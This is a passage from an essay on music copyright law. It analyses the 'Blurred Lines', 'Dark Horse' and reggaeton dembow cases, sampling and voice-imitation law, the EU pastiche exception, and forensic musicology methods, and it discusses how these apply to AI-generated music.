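The family's other musicologist, Ingrid Monson of Harvard, played three mash-ups that combined Gaye's vocals with the "Blurred Lines" accompaniment and the "Blurred Lines" vocals with Gaye's accompaniment. These were weak evidence because a mash-up shows that two songs are compatible, and many songs are. The judge excluded a video that would have shown the jurors this, in which the comedy group Axis of Awesome sings 38 popular songs over a single four-chord progression. The first two chords of that progression are the only chords in "Blurred Lines".

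In March 2015 the jury found Williams and Thicke liable and cleared the rapper Clifford Harris (T.I.) and the record companies. It awarded $4 million in damages and about $3.4 million of the two writers' profits. The judge cut the damages to half of the $6,377,055 in publishing revenue that the parties had agreed on, because he had mistakenly told the jurors the figure was $8 million. He also reduced the award of Williams's profits, which brought the total to about $5.3 million. He gave the family half of all future songwriting and publishing revenue. The 50 percent rate came from a licensing expert who had played snippets of the two songs back and forth.

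Two of the three appeals judges upheld the verdict against Williams and Thicke without comparing the songs. Judge Milan Smith wrote that, after a full trial, an appeals court cannot review a trial judge's earlier refusal to grant summary judgment in a factual dispute like this one. The appeals court also could not decide the case as a matter of law, because neither side had asked the trial judge to do so before the jury began deliberating. The writers could still argue that the weight of the evidence entitled them to a new trial, but they would win only if there was "an absolute absence of evidence" for the verdict. They lost that argument because Finell's testimony supported the verdict. Smith denied that the decision would "grant license to copyright a musical style or 'groove'" and described it as a cautionary tale for trial lawyers.

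One part of the majority opinion did concern substance. Williams and Thicke had argued that Gaye's song deserved only "thin" protection, under which a later work infringes only if it is virtually identical. The majority rejected this argument because composers have a wide range of choices.

Nguyen did compare the songs, and concluded that her colleagues had let Gaye's family "accomplish what no one has before: copyright a musical style". The signature phrase lasts under four seconds and has 10 notes in Gaye's song and 12 in "Blurred Lines". No note in one song's phrase has the same pitch, rhythm and placement as a note in the other's. Finell had listed as similarities the repeated notes at the start, a run of six eighth notes, five shared pitches (three in a row going up, two going down) and a last syllable sung over several notes. Nguyen answered that Beethoven's Fifth and "Happy Birthday"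 also open with repeated notes, and that the five shared pitches fall at different points in the bar.

She also counted the possible three-note sequences. Twelve pitches allow 12^3, or 1,728. The seven-note scale, which Finell had testified songwriters seldom leave, allows only 7^3, or 343. The Copyright Office registered more than 40,000 sound recordings in 2016 alone, far more than either total.

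Nguyen's argument about the notes is stronger, and the majority barely contested it. Smith's best reply was that judges have no training in musicology, so they should leave disagreements between experts to the jury. But that lets a jury treat a groove as one side's property whenever an expert lists enough features, and despite Smith's assurance about style, the defendants still had to pay. Someone who asks a generator for late-1970s party funk will get music with much the same kinds of features. *Skidmore* has since reduced the danger by requiring plaintiffs to show how common elements form a particular pattern.

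### A rhythm that became a genre

The largest test of that requirement is a lawsuit over a drum beat. In 1989 the Jamaican producers Cleveland "Clevie" Browne and Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson released an instrumental called "Fish Market". Its beat, which The San Juan Daily Star spells out as "boom, ch-boom, chick", runs through reggaeton, where musicians call it dembow. Browne sued in 2021, together with Johnson's heirs. They eventually made claims over about 1,800 songs, including "Despacito", against more than 150 defendants, including Bad Bunny and Drake.

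Bad Bunny's lawyers objected that the suit "seeks to monopolize practically the entire reggaetón musical genre", in a passage Radio X quoted. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because only earlier music, not later copying, could have made the beat common property in 1989. Stephen Doniger, a lawyer for the producers, told Billboard that the beat combines seven elements in a way nobody has found in any earlier work, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

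The producers needed seven elements because there are few possible rhythms as simple as the basic dembow. If two beats are divided into eight equal slots, the basic dembow has a bass drum in slots 1 and 5 and a snare in slots 4 and 7. If the bass drum stays on the beat, as it does in most dance music, there are only 15 ways to put two snare hits in the six remaining slots, and no court should give anyone exclusive rights to one of them for decades. Adding detail makes the combination more plausibly original, but it also makes any particular reggaeton song less likely to contain the whole combination. In *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case* (2026), the forensic musicologist Brian McBrearty writes that he has asked since 2023 for the single clearest example of "Fish Market" inside another record, and that nobody has produced one.

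On July 1, 2026, Judge André Birotte Jr. in Los Angeles found genuine factual disputes over whether the pattern was original enough to protect and left the question to a jury, as Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026) explains. Two months later he reversed himself. The producers own the composition and recording of "Fish Market", the composition of the 1990 song "Dem Bow", and only the recording of another version, "Pounder (Dub Mix II)". Birotte found no proof that any one of these works contained the full two-bar pattern described in their complaint. He wrote that building it from several would be "an attempt to create the asserted copyrighted work through the litigation itself", according to the order quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Bad Bunny wins crucial reggaeton 'dembow' rhythm ruling*.

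On December 4, the judge refused to reconsider his ruling but conceded that the Ninth Circuit "may disagree" (Costa, 2026, *Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case*). The producers' lawyers intend to appeal, according to Metro Puerto Rico (2026, *Bad Bunny y Daddy Yankee logran otra victoria judicial en defensa del reguetón*). For now, the only remaining claims are that songs sampled the "Fish Market" recording.

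Birotte expressly did not decide whether the rhythm is original, so it is still unknown whether the founders of a genre can own its beat. His ruling that a plaintiff must point to one work containing everything claimed may matter more for AI music. An artist who complains that an output sounds like "my songs" has probably assembled a style from several of them, and under this ruling that claim would fail before any jury heard the music.

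### Imitating a recording and duplicating it

A label's rights in a recording are narrower than a songwriter's in a song. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the recording's owner can stop others from making copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording", and from remixing or rearranging those sounds. The owner has no claim against a recording that consists entirely of "an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original.

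Congress extended copyright to recordings mainly to stop tape piracy and did not want to stop cover versions. It explained in a 1976 report that imitating another performer's recording, even as exactly as possible, does not infringe the recording. Taylor Swift relied on this rule when she re-recorded albums whose original masters belonged to someone else.

American appeals courts disagree about how much of a recording a musician may copy. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the rap group N.W.A had taken a two-second guitar figure from a Funkadelic record, lowered its pitch and looped it. The trial judge thought no reasonable juror would recognize the source. The Sixth Circuit reversed, writing "Get a license or do not sample." Its judges read the word "entirely" in section 114(b) to mean that only a recording made entirely of new sounds is safe, and they concluded that even the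 smallest sample infringes.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), which concerned a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue". The majority said that although a recording made entirely of imitated sounds is lawful, it does not follow that a recording with any duplicated sound is unlawful. Ordinary copyright law ignores trivial copying, and the majority saw no sign that Congress had meant to treat recordings differently. In the western states, a sample is therefore too small to matter if "the average audience would not recognize the appropriation", a test that the Ninth Circuit repeated in the "Blurred Lines" case. The *VMG Salsoul* majority is right about the logic, though *Bridgeport* gives people who sample recordings a rule that is easy to follow.

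A rule with no minimum length would be much harder to apply to a generator. At MusicGen's rate of 200 tokens a second, the "Vogue" horn hit would take 46 tokens. Since MusicGen has a limited vocabulary of tokens, very short sequences will recur across unrelated recordings. Applying the rule requires some way to tell whose sound a given fiftieth of a second is, and at that scale there may be no answer.

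Whether a model trained on a recording duplicates its sounds or only imitates them is a threshold question that remains open. A developer can argue that the software computes every output afresh from parameters shaped by millions of recordings, so no part of the original audio passes into the new track. On this argument, the track contains "other sounds", as it would if session musicians had studied the record and played something similar.

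A label can reply that an MP3 player also computes its audio from compressed data, yet everyone accepts that an MP3 duplicates the recording. The words "directly or indirectly" also suggest that Congress expected some sounds to be copied through intermediate steps. If a model encodes a performance during training and later decodes something very close to it, the label would call the result a lossy copy.

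Both comparisons are sound, and each rebuts the other side's simplest argument. Playing an MP3 involves fresh computation but still duplicates the recording, so fresh computation alone does not make an output an imitation. Nor does learning from a recording by itself make an output a duplicate, since session musicians can learn from one and produce only an imitation. One generator could plausibly imitate the sounds of most recordings and recapture those of a few that it has memorized. The strongest evidence of recapture would be accidents of one performance, such as a breath or a slightly late entry, which a session player would have no reason to reproduce. The copies that a developer makes in assembling its training data are duplicates of the recordings whatever the outputs are.

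### Claims over voices and names

Performers can sometimes stop an imitation that copyright allows. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency, which had licensed the song, hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Section 114(b) ruled out any claim over the recording. But in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is a tort under California law. Tom Waits won a similar case over a Doritos commercial in 1992. Tennessee went further in 2024 by extending its publicity law to simulated voices.

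Four musicians are now trying to apply this body of law to an AI music generator. Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle sued Suno in Massachusetts on August 31, 2026, on behalf of a proposed class that could include millions of musicians. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on the publicity laws of many states and on Illinois's biometric data law. It does not allege that Suno reproduced any recording. The musicians also claim "no ownership of country music, of Americana music, or of any genre", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

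The plaintiffs' evidence is a series of prompts that each contained only a musician's name. "Ed Calle", the name the saxophonist uses, produced two songs that Suno described as "latin jazz with a swinging mambo pulse", with a picture of a saxophone among palm trees. "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock shuffle. "buddy guy" produced an electric Chicago blues whose vocals, the plaintiffs say, evoke Buddy Guy's timbre and phrasing. Suno has said publicly that it does not use artist names as a category of training data and that it filters them out of prompts, but these names evidently got through.

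The plaintiffs argue that the resemblance must come from how Suno trained and built its system, because "nothing but the name went in". That doesn't follow for most of these examples. A language model trained on an encyclopedia could describe Ed Calle as a Latin jazz saxophonist and pass that description to a generator that contains nothing specific to him. The Buddy Guy track is better evidence, because an encyclopedia does not convey the sound of a voice. Even so, its weight depends on how often the system produces a similar voice for an invented Chicago bluesman. Experiments are needed to determine whether models contain separable representations of individual artists.

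The law is uncertain too. In Midler's case the imitation advertised cars, whereas here it is the product. FindLaw calls the theory ambitious, since the court would have to accept that a model can exploit a musician's identity without a photograph or a direct voice clone. Federal copyright law can also displace state claims that protect the same rights. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected a singer's claim over her voice because the defendant had used her recording under a license from the label. Midler's claim survived because Ford's agency had only imitated her. That may explain why Isbell and the other plaintiffs carefully avoid alleging that Suno reproduced a recording. Performers have a better chance if Suno's outputs imitate them than if the outputs duplicate recordings, because claims over duplicated recordings belong mostly to the labels.

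The Illinois claim concerns voiceprints, which are numerical descriptions of a voice. Other musicians have brought proposed class actions on that basis against Suno, Google and Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio, according to the ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. These claims depend on what the companies extracted and stored, so no one would have to compare two songs. Nor would anyone have to compare two songs to argue market dilution, the theory that a large volume of similar music can count against a developer's fair use defense.

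### Pastiche in Europe

In ordinary speech, a pastiche is a work in someone else's style, and European copyright law, like American law, does not protect style as such. In European Union law, "pastiche" is also an exception, listed beside caricature and parody in the 2001 copyright directive, that permits some uses of protected elements without the owner's consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the first binding definition of the term on April 14, 2026, in case C-590/23, *Pelham*.

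The dispute goes back to 1997, when the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) under Sabrina Setlur's rap track "Nur mir" (IP Helpdesk, *CJEU Grand Chamber defines the pastiche exception in EU copyright law*, 2026). In an earlier round in 2019, the court held that an unauthorized sample infringes the record producer's rights unless the new track uses it in a modified form unrecognizable to the ear (Lacourt, *CJEU*, 2026). The "Vogue" horn hit might pass that test if the ordinary listener could not recognize it. Kraftwerk's loop was easier to recognize, so Pelham needed an exception to the producer's rights.

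The CJEU has held that sampling can qualify as pastiche if the new work recalls an existing one, differs from it perceptibly, and uses its protected elements to engage in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU Clarifies the 'Pastiche' Exception Under EU Copyright Law* (2026). The exception is meant to balance copyright and the freedom of the arts fairly, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026). The judges declined to extend it to all creative reuse, and it does not cover plagiarism, as Electron Libre's *Kraftwerk case* (2026) reports.

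Under the two rulings, a sampler is safe if nobody can recognize the source, and may be safe if the audience recognizes it and hears the new work as a response to it. Neither ruling protects a sampler whose audience recognizes the source but hears no response. An AI track that repeats a memorized chorus its user never asked for would usually be in that position, since it is hard to see who would be responding to the source.

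### One output, two choruses

Suppose a soul singer had a hit in 2010 with a 16-note chorus melody, and a user asks an AI music generator for a ballad in her style. The first output has four common chords, horn stabs and a rasping voice much like hers, but the melody and words are new. A second output is identical except that its chorus uses the chorus melody from her hit.

The first output should not infringe her composition, because it takes only style, but *Williams* makes this less certain. Her song is recent enough that the sheet-music limit does not apply, so her musicologist could use the recording to show what she composed and would have more features to list than Finell had. *Skidmore* and the dembow ruling would help the defense, particularly if the features came from several of her songs.

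The second output very probably infringes, assuming the melody is original and its rhythm matches too. If the song was in the training data, the 16 matching notes are unlikely to be a coincidence. The new lyrics are no defense, since the melody is protected expression on its own.

The singer's label may have no claim over either output. If a court regards synthesized sounds as imitations, section 114(b) permits both, though her publisher can still sue over the second chorus. But if one of the horn stabs duplicates the stab on her record, both outputs would infringe in Nashville under *Bridgeport*, however short the stab. In Los Angeles, under *VMG Salsoul*, the label would lose unless an average audience could recognize the stab.

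A claim over her voice depends on whether listeners would take the voice for hers, whether the user or the company traded on her name, and whether the state's law covers songs as well as commercials. The chorus melody makes no difference to that claim, so the first output, though probably lawful under copyright, is as exposed to it as the second.

A European court would not need to apply the pastiche exception to the first output, because it uses nothing protected. The second recalls her hit but is perceptibly different, so the outcome would depend on whether it engages in a dialogue with the original. New lyrics that mocked or answered the original might create that dialogue. An ordinary love song set to her melody and in her style looks much more like plagiarism.

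## What forensic musicologists do, and how their testimony has fared

Before any of those rules could apply, someone would have to show that the second chorus contains the singer's melody and that the melody was new when she recorded it. In American cases, a forensic musicologist usually does this. According to the Central District of California's *Stone v. Carey* (2025), the Ninth Circuit requires expert testimony in music disputes because it considers it unrealistic to expect trial judges to know musicology.

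Most forensic musicology never reaches court. Wilbur (2020), who had testified for Williams and Thicke, reported doing 12 preliminary comparisons and seven analyses of samples in 2019, but only a few litigation reports. She estimated that 95 percent of disputes settle.

### Comparing two melodies

The musicologist listens for passages that sound alike and writes them out in notation. Joe Bennett, a forensic musicologist interviewed for Berklee Online's *Essential Skills Every Forensic Musicologist Needs to Analyze Songs*, says this requires the ability to identify a melody's notes and rhythm by ear. The musicologist then moves both passages into the same key, since changing the key doesn't change the tune. Next, the musicologist lines up the phrases and compares their pitches, note lengths, positions in the bar (metric placement) and chords.

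The table shows two invented phrases, each with eight notes spread over two bars of four beats. Song A is in C major and song B is in D major. "1:3½" means halfway through the third beat of bar 1, and the number in parentheses is the note's length in beats.

| Note | Song A | Song B as sung | Song B in C | Song A timing | Song B timing | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | A | G | 1:1 (1) | 1:1 (1) | yes |
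| 2 | E | F♯ | E | 1:2 (1) | 1:2 (1) | yes |
| 3 | G | A | G | 1:3 (½) | 1:3 (1) | no |
| 4 | A | B | A | 1:3½ (½) | 1:4 (½) | no |
| 5 | G | A | G | 1:4 (1) | 1:4½ (½) | no |
| 6 | E | F♯ | E | 2:1 (1) | 2:1 (1) | yes |
| 7 | D | E | D | 2:2 (1) | 2:2 (1) | yes |
| 8 | C | F♯ | E | 2:3 (2) | 2:3 (2) | no |

The songs have no matching pitches in the keys in which they are sung. When both are put in the same key, seven of the eight pitches match, but only four of those notes also match in length and position. If song A moves from a C chord to A minor in the second bar while song B stays on its home chord, the harmony matches in one bar out of two.

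The musicologist then searches for prior art, meaning earlier music with the same material. Suppose a nursery rhyme has song A's first six notes in the same rhythm. Nobody can own those six notes, so the only full match left is the D in the second bar. The plaintiff's musicologist could reply that the nursery rhyme stops before the D, so the longer phrase is still an original combination.

The two songs therefore have seven, four or one matching notes, depending on what the expert counts. The higher numbers are better evidence that the writer of song B had heard song A. The lowest better indicates how much of song A's protected expression is in song B. The nursery rhyme also weakens the evidence of copying, because the writer of song B might have taken the notes from it.

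Experts also have to decide which features matter in a given genre. Wilbur notes that rhythm is often more important than melody in hip-hop, where she would look closely at the accents and intonation of the words.

### The eight notes in "Dark Horse"

A jury heard testimony based on this method in the suit over Katy Perry's "Dark Horse," which ended with the Ninth Circuit's *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). In 2007 Chike Ojukwu recorded a simple tune on a free music website, and he later sold it to Marcus Gray, a Christian rapper who performs as Flame. Gray used it as the ostinato, or repeating instrumental figure, of "Joyful Noise" (2008), which got little radio play but millions of views on YouTube and MySpace. Perry and her collaborators made "Dark Horse" in 2013. She testified that they had listened to several short musical fragments in a studio and that her favorite became the song's ostinato.

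Both ostinatos use the minor scale. Written in A minor, the "Dark Horse" ostinato is C C C C B B A E, and the "Joyful Noise" ostinato alternates between C C C C B B B A and C C C C B B B F. All the notes are the same length. Over two repetitions, 12 of the 16 notes match in pitch, length and position, a higher proportion than in the invented example.

Todd Decker, the plaintiffs' musicologist, told the jury in 2019 that there were "five or six points of similarity" between the ostinatos (repeated musical figures). He listed their length, rhythm, pitches, melodic shape, timbre (quality of sound) and place in the mix. He said that no single similarity would have persuaded him, but the combination did. He conceded that the ostinatos differed in some ways, and said that no composer was entitled to monopolize the even rhythm.

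Lawrence Ferrara, the defense musicologist, pointed out that the ostinatos end differently, with "Dark Horse" leaping from A to E and "Joyful Noise" moving by step from B to A. He also testified that "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" contains the sequence of six scale notes that the ostinatos share, and that "Merrily We Roll Along" contains nearly the same one. Decker thought these old songs were unimportant, but nobody disputed that they contained the notes.

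The jury found that Perry and her co-defendants had a reasonable chance to hear "Joyful Noise" and had used protected material from it. It awarded the plaintiffs 22.5 percent of the net profits from "Dark Horse", for a total of about $2.8 million.

Judge Christina Snyder threw out the verdict. She found that no single similarity Decker identified was protected by copyright, and that their combination was not original. She added that even if the combination deserved thin protection, the ostinatos were not virtually identical, as infringement would then require.

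Three appeals judges agreed with her in March 2022. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, as he had in the "Blurred Lines" case. He accepted that appeals courts should be reluctant to second-guess a jury about how songs sound to ordinary listeners, but judges must decide for themselves whether the objective similarities are legally sufficient. Decker had called both synthesizer sounds "artificial" and "pingy", but Gray was suing over a composition, and owning a composition doesn't cover the sound of a synthesizer. Smith also wrote that a sequence of eight pitches alone cannot be protected, although an eight-note melody can be because it includes rhythm.

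That left the combination, and Smith described the shared part as a two-note snippet of a descending minor scale, with some notes repeated. This makes the figure sound more trivial than it is, since most short tunes are a few scale notes with repetitions. The old songs support the ruling better. "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" is in a major key, but its opening shows that the sequence of scale notes was familiar long before "Joyful Noise". The two ostinatos differ after that sequence.

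The number of matching notes does not decide these cases. The "Blurred Lines" verdict survived even though the songs had far less note-for-note similarity than those in Perry's case, partly because the defense lawyers had not asked in time for the kind of ruling that Perry's lawyers won.

### Which experts a court will hear

Federal judges must also decide whether an expert may testify. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. The judge assesses the expert's method rather than whether the conclusion is correct.

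In *Stone v. Carey*, one side's experts failed that test. Andy Stone, who performs as Vince Vance, and Troy Powers released "All I Want for Christmas Is You" in 1989. They sued Mariah Carey and Walter Afanasieff over the much more famous 1994 song with the same title. The judge first considered the expert evidence on objective similarity.

Ferrara testified for the defense again and submitted a 163-page initial report. He compared the songs' structure, harmony, rhythm, melody and lyrics, first separately and then together, and gave less weight to key, tempo, instrumentation and genre. He found that no corresponding notes in the melodies sung to the title words matched in pitch or length. He found that at least 19 of 38 earlier Christmas songs used the idea behind the title. He also found significant musical similarities between the plaintiffs' song and a 1964 Bobby Vinton recording.

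The plaintiffs' experts were Robert Fink of UCLA and Matthew Sakakeeny of Tulane. The judge accepted both as qualified musicologists but excluded their reports. Fink's report was six paragraphs long, and he called it preliminary. He claimed that four pitches matched in the same title phrase but did not consider their rhythm, which he later admitted was different. He also gave one similarity more weight because there was evidence of access, applying the inverse ratio rule four years after the Ninth Circuit abolished it. Sakakeeny estimated that Carey had copied or modified half of the earlier song's lyrics, but he counted "silver bells" and "sleigh rides" as matches for "sleigh bells". Neither expert had searched for prior art.

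With those reports excluded, nothing contradicted Ferrara, and Carey won without a trial. The judge also imposed sanctions for a motion she found frivolous. Fink testified that nobody had asked him to write a full report, so the result is little evidence of what a thorough one for the plaintiffs would have shown.

The judge relied partly on an earlier case in which the court had excluded the plaintiff's musicologist and ruled that "You Raise Me Up" was not substantially similar to an Icelandic song (summarized in Loeb & Loeb, *Johannsongs-Publishing, Ltd. v. Rolf Lovland*, 2020). That musicologist had also failed to set aside elements found in prior art before comparing the songs.

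The Ninth Circuit endorsed the same requirement for film in *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (2026). It upheld the exclusion of a report by Henry Bean, a screenwriter, that compared *Top Gun: Maverick* with a 1983 magazine article about the Navy's fighter school. Bean had suggested that "maybe nothing" in the article was unprotectable, and the similarities he listed included a brass bell that hangs in a real bar. The court added that his report would not have been enough to get the plaintiffs a trial even if admissible, because conflicting expert reports do not automatically create a question for a jury.

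Other judges have been more willing to let juries choose between experts. In the dembow case, Judge Birotte complained of "an army of experts basically shooting at each other", as Courthouse News reported, but he admitted most of them in his July 2026 order. He reasoned that disputes over how they separated common from original material affected the weight of their testimony, not its admissibility. He barred Browne and a mixing engineer from giving expert opinions on the originality of "Fish Market", according to Loeb & Loeb. They knew how the record was made but had no reliable method for judging whether it was new. His September reversal concerned what the producers owned.

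Two other plaintiffs got further than Stone by relying on a combination of musical elements. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit revived a suit over two liturgical songs in which the plaintiff's expert had found 23 similarities in pitch, rhythm and melodic development (IP Update, *Striking a chord*). In the revived suit over "Dancing With a Stranger", the same court had held that a hook could be protected as a distinctive arrangement of common elements (Loeb & Loeb, *Sound and Color, LLC v. Samuel Smith*, 2025). The plaintiffs have since dropped their argument about access and must show that the songs are strikingly similar (Giacomazzo, *Sam Smith and Normani’s ‘Dancing with a Stranger’ Copyright Fight*, 2026). Judge Wesley Hsu has sent the case to trial, finding a genuine dispute over both striking similarity and independent creation (The News International, *Sam Smith copyright breach lawsuit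 heads to trial*, 2026).

Courts are fairly consistent about the minimum they require of expert testimony, at least in the western states. An expert who ignores prior art or counts common elements as if the plaintiff owned them risks having the testimony excluded. When both sides' experts meet that minimum, the outcome depends heavily on how willing the judge is to decide between them.

### Paid opinions and unknown error rates

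The parties choose and pay the experts, and the method gives experts plenty of room to help their clients. GW Law's *New Technology* describes how a plaintiff's witness could "normalize" two melodies from an old case, *Hein v. Harris*. The witness might reasonably play both in the same key, at the same speed and on the same instrument, but might also add or drop upbeats and flatten syncopated rhythms. In the paper's invented example, ignoring the different rhythm of notes 3 to 5 raises full matches from four to seven. In *Stone*, Ferrara and Fink compared the same title phrase, and Ferrara found no corresponding pitches while Fink found four.

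Experts can also choose which passages to compare. Two 200-note melodies have 196 five-note sequences each, which makes 38,416 possible pairs. If every note were chosen at random from a seven-note scale, each pair would have a 1 in 16,807 chance of matching, so two unrelated melodies would have about 2.3 matching pairs on average. Real melodies favor certain notes and small steps, which makes coincidences more common. A list of short matches is therefore weak evidence unless the expert says how much music they searched.

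Critics also complain that notation leaves out much of what people hear, including timbre and production. This is partly useful in a composition claim, because it keeps the expert from counting a synthesizer's sound as part of the song, but it is a serious gap when the plaintiff owns the recording.

Nobody knows how often forensic musicologists are wrong, and this is the hardest criticism of their work to answer. The U.S. National Research Council complained in 2009 that few forensic methods had adequate measures of their accuracy. Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints from known sources, but musicologists usually work on unique disputes in which the truth about copying never comes out. Verdicts are not a reliable guide to it. In the "Dark Horse" case, the jury and the judges who overruled it disagreed about whether copyright protected the ostinato, and neither decision established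 whether Perry's team had copied it.

Brian McBrearty, a practicing expert, replies in Musicologize's *Music Expert Witness Services*, a page on his own business site, that the role is deliberately narrow and consists of describing the musical facts. He also denies that disagreement between experts means the answer is uncertain. In Musicologize's *The Reggaeton Case Survives Again, And Nothing About It Got Better*, he criticizes courts for treating such disputes as toss-ups when a simple explanation would settle them. But he approves of Birotte's refusal to accept the creators' personal impressions as a method.

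Experts sometimes say things that hurt the side paying them. Decker's admissions about rhythm and timbre helped the judges overturn the verdict his clients had won. In the "Dancing With a Stranger" case, a defense musicologist called the argument that songs are similar because a keyboard has only 88 notes "worthless," according to a brief quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Experts also have reason to be candid in private work, since a client deciding whether to release a song or settle a claim needs to hear about a weak case early. This is a fair answer to the charge that experts say whatever they are paid to say, but honest experts can still be wrong, and it doesn't show how often they are.

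### Fishman's case for melody

Giving experts less to compare is one way to reduce their discretion. In *Music as a Matter of Law*, Fishman (2018) argues for keeping melody as the main test of infringement. He defines melody as the notes and durations a person would hum if asked for a few bars of a song. American courts relied on it from the nineteenth century onward and treated rhythm, harmony and orchestration as peripheral. In 1952, one judge called melody the "finger prints" of a composition.

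Fishman considers decisions that look beyond melody, such as "Blurred Lines", more faithful to general copyright doctrine than the older ones, because copyright normally protects many features of a work. But he objects that the general doctrine makes infringement hard to predict. By concentrating on melody, music courts had accidentally given songwriters a clearer rule. He calls the idea that melody is the main source of music's value a useful fiction.

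Fishman's proposal would probably have changed the result in "Blurred Lines", because the melodies had little in common and Finell's list of other features would have carried little weight. Fishman also quotes an interview in which Ferrara called melody "the meat in a copyright issue".

Fishman's melody test would disadvantage musicians whose originality lies outside melody, such as the producers of "Fish Market". He accepts that the original preference for melody was culturally narrow, but his rule would keep much of its effect. It would also be less predictable than it sounds, because experts could still report seven matches, four or one in the invented example, which concerns only melody. The test would mainly prevent cases built on long lists of other features, which is useful when the complaint is about style. It would be harder to manipulate if courts also required the rhythm to match,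 as Smith did in *Gray*.

### Using the method on AI music

Most of the comparison works the same way on an AI-generated song. A musicologist can transcribe the track, move it into the original's key and count matches without knowing who or what composed it. Common material also remains free to use. Reproducing the six notes shared by "Joyful Noise" and "Dark Horse" would not infringe the composition, even if engineers could prove that the generator had memorized them.

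Musicologize's *What does a forensic musicologist do?* divides the question of whether copying happened into access, similarity and originality. If the song was in the training data, access is settled, but nobody can testify about how the generator arrived at the melody in the way Perry testified about choosing her ostinato. The closest substitute for that testimony is the developer's records of the prompt and settings. An expert also needs the prompt because matches that follow from lyrics the user typed in are poor evidence that the model had memorized the tune.

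The expert also needs to know how many outputs someone generated before finding the one submitted in court. If each output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a certain match by coincidence, the chance that at least one of 1,000 outputs contains it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Someone who submits only the closest output can therefore make a coincidence look like memorization. This selection affects the proof of copying but not how much of the original's protected expression the output contains.

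Prior art searches would have to be much larger. Ferrara's 38 Christmas songs were enough to show that a lyrical idea was common, but a generator trained on millions of recordings could have learned a phrase from any of those recordings. If the phrase occurs in 50 of them, a close match with one is weak evidence that the model drew on that recording. Searching at this scale requires software. In *Gray*, outside parties told the trial judge that they had found many similar tunes in musical databases, although the appeals judges did not rely on this.

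Claims over sound recordings need different expertise. Notation can show that two singers perform the same melody, but not whether an output reproduces the incidental details of one performance. An audio engineer would have to compare the sounds directly. In the dembow case, Birotte excluded a technical analysis of audio files because it came too late and went beyond a proper rebuttal, so his ruling does not bar such an analysis when it is submitted on time and within the proper scope.

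Judges may also do without musicologists. The Munich court compared the six songs itself and refused to appoint an expert, a decision McBrearty has criticized.

AI music offers a way to measure the experts' accuracy, which disputes between human songwriters rarely do. Researchers could train one model with a particular song and another without it, then give musicologists outputs from both without saying which is which. If the experts could not tell the outputs apart, courts would have reason to doubt their opinions about whether a model had copied. Their analysis of how much two songs have in common, and how much of that appeared in earlier music, would still be useful.

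## Experiments with listeners and similarity algorithms

The error rate of forensic musicologists is unknown, but researchers have tested ordinary listeners and similarity software, mostly on songs from old lawsuits. For AI music, the two errors that matter most are finding infringement in a song that shares only a style with the original and missing a copied melody in a new arrangement.

### The same songs in different arrangements

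In 2011 Jamie Lund of St. Mary's University School of Law published an experiment on the lay listener test from *Arnstein*. Jurors in a composition case usually listen to recordings, so they also hear the tempo, instruments and singing style of each performance. Lund suspected that these features influence jurors even when the plaintiff owns only the composition.

She used two pairs of songs from real cases. *Music Copyright Project*, the experiment's web page, explains that some participants heard a pair in similar performances, while others heard the same compositions in performances that differed in tempo, key, instruments and style. Both groups then judged whether the songs were substantially similar under a standard jury instruction.

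The first pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and an earlier song, "One of Those Love Songs". When the performances were similar, 86 percent of participants found the songs substantially similar. When only the arrangement was changed to make the performances differ, 85 percent found that the songs were not, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell.

The effect was weaker for the second pair, "Pour Toi" and "Feelings". The project page suggests that arrangement matters less when two melodies are nearly identical, as these are. The reviewer says the order in which people heard the songs could also explain the difference. Two pairs are too few to show why the effect was weaker or how often arrangement would change a verdict.

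Someone who asks a generator for a song in a given style will usually get instruments, tempo and vocals similar to those of existing songs in that style. This resembles Lund's first condition, and jurors may mistake the similar style for a similar composition. But if the user asks for bossa nova and the generator returns a memorized rock chorus in that style, jurors may miss the copying.

George Harrison's case illustrates the second danger. In *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020) had 20 people judge 17 disputes. Only 25 percent thought "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine" after hearing excerpts from the recordings, and 45 percent did after hearing just the melodies. In both conditions, most listeners disagreed with the judge, who had compared the melodies phrase by phrase and ruled against Harrison.

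### Information that jurors should ignore

Jurors have usually heard evidence about how the defendant made a work before they compare it with the plaintiff's. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) used images instead of music to test whether such evidence changes the comparison.

In the first experiment, 152 online participants rated the similarity of eight pairs of images on a scale of 1 to 7. The instructions told everyone to consider only the images. One group also read that the creator of the second image had copied the first, while the other read that the creator had not known about the first image. The average rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second. If the information had no effect, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

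The effect varied a lot between images. One pair of rugs rose from 3.51 to 4.20, but a pair based on *American Gothic* barely changed. Without the two rug pairs with the largest differences, the overall result was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068).

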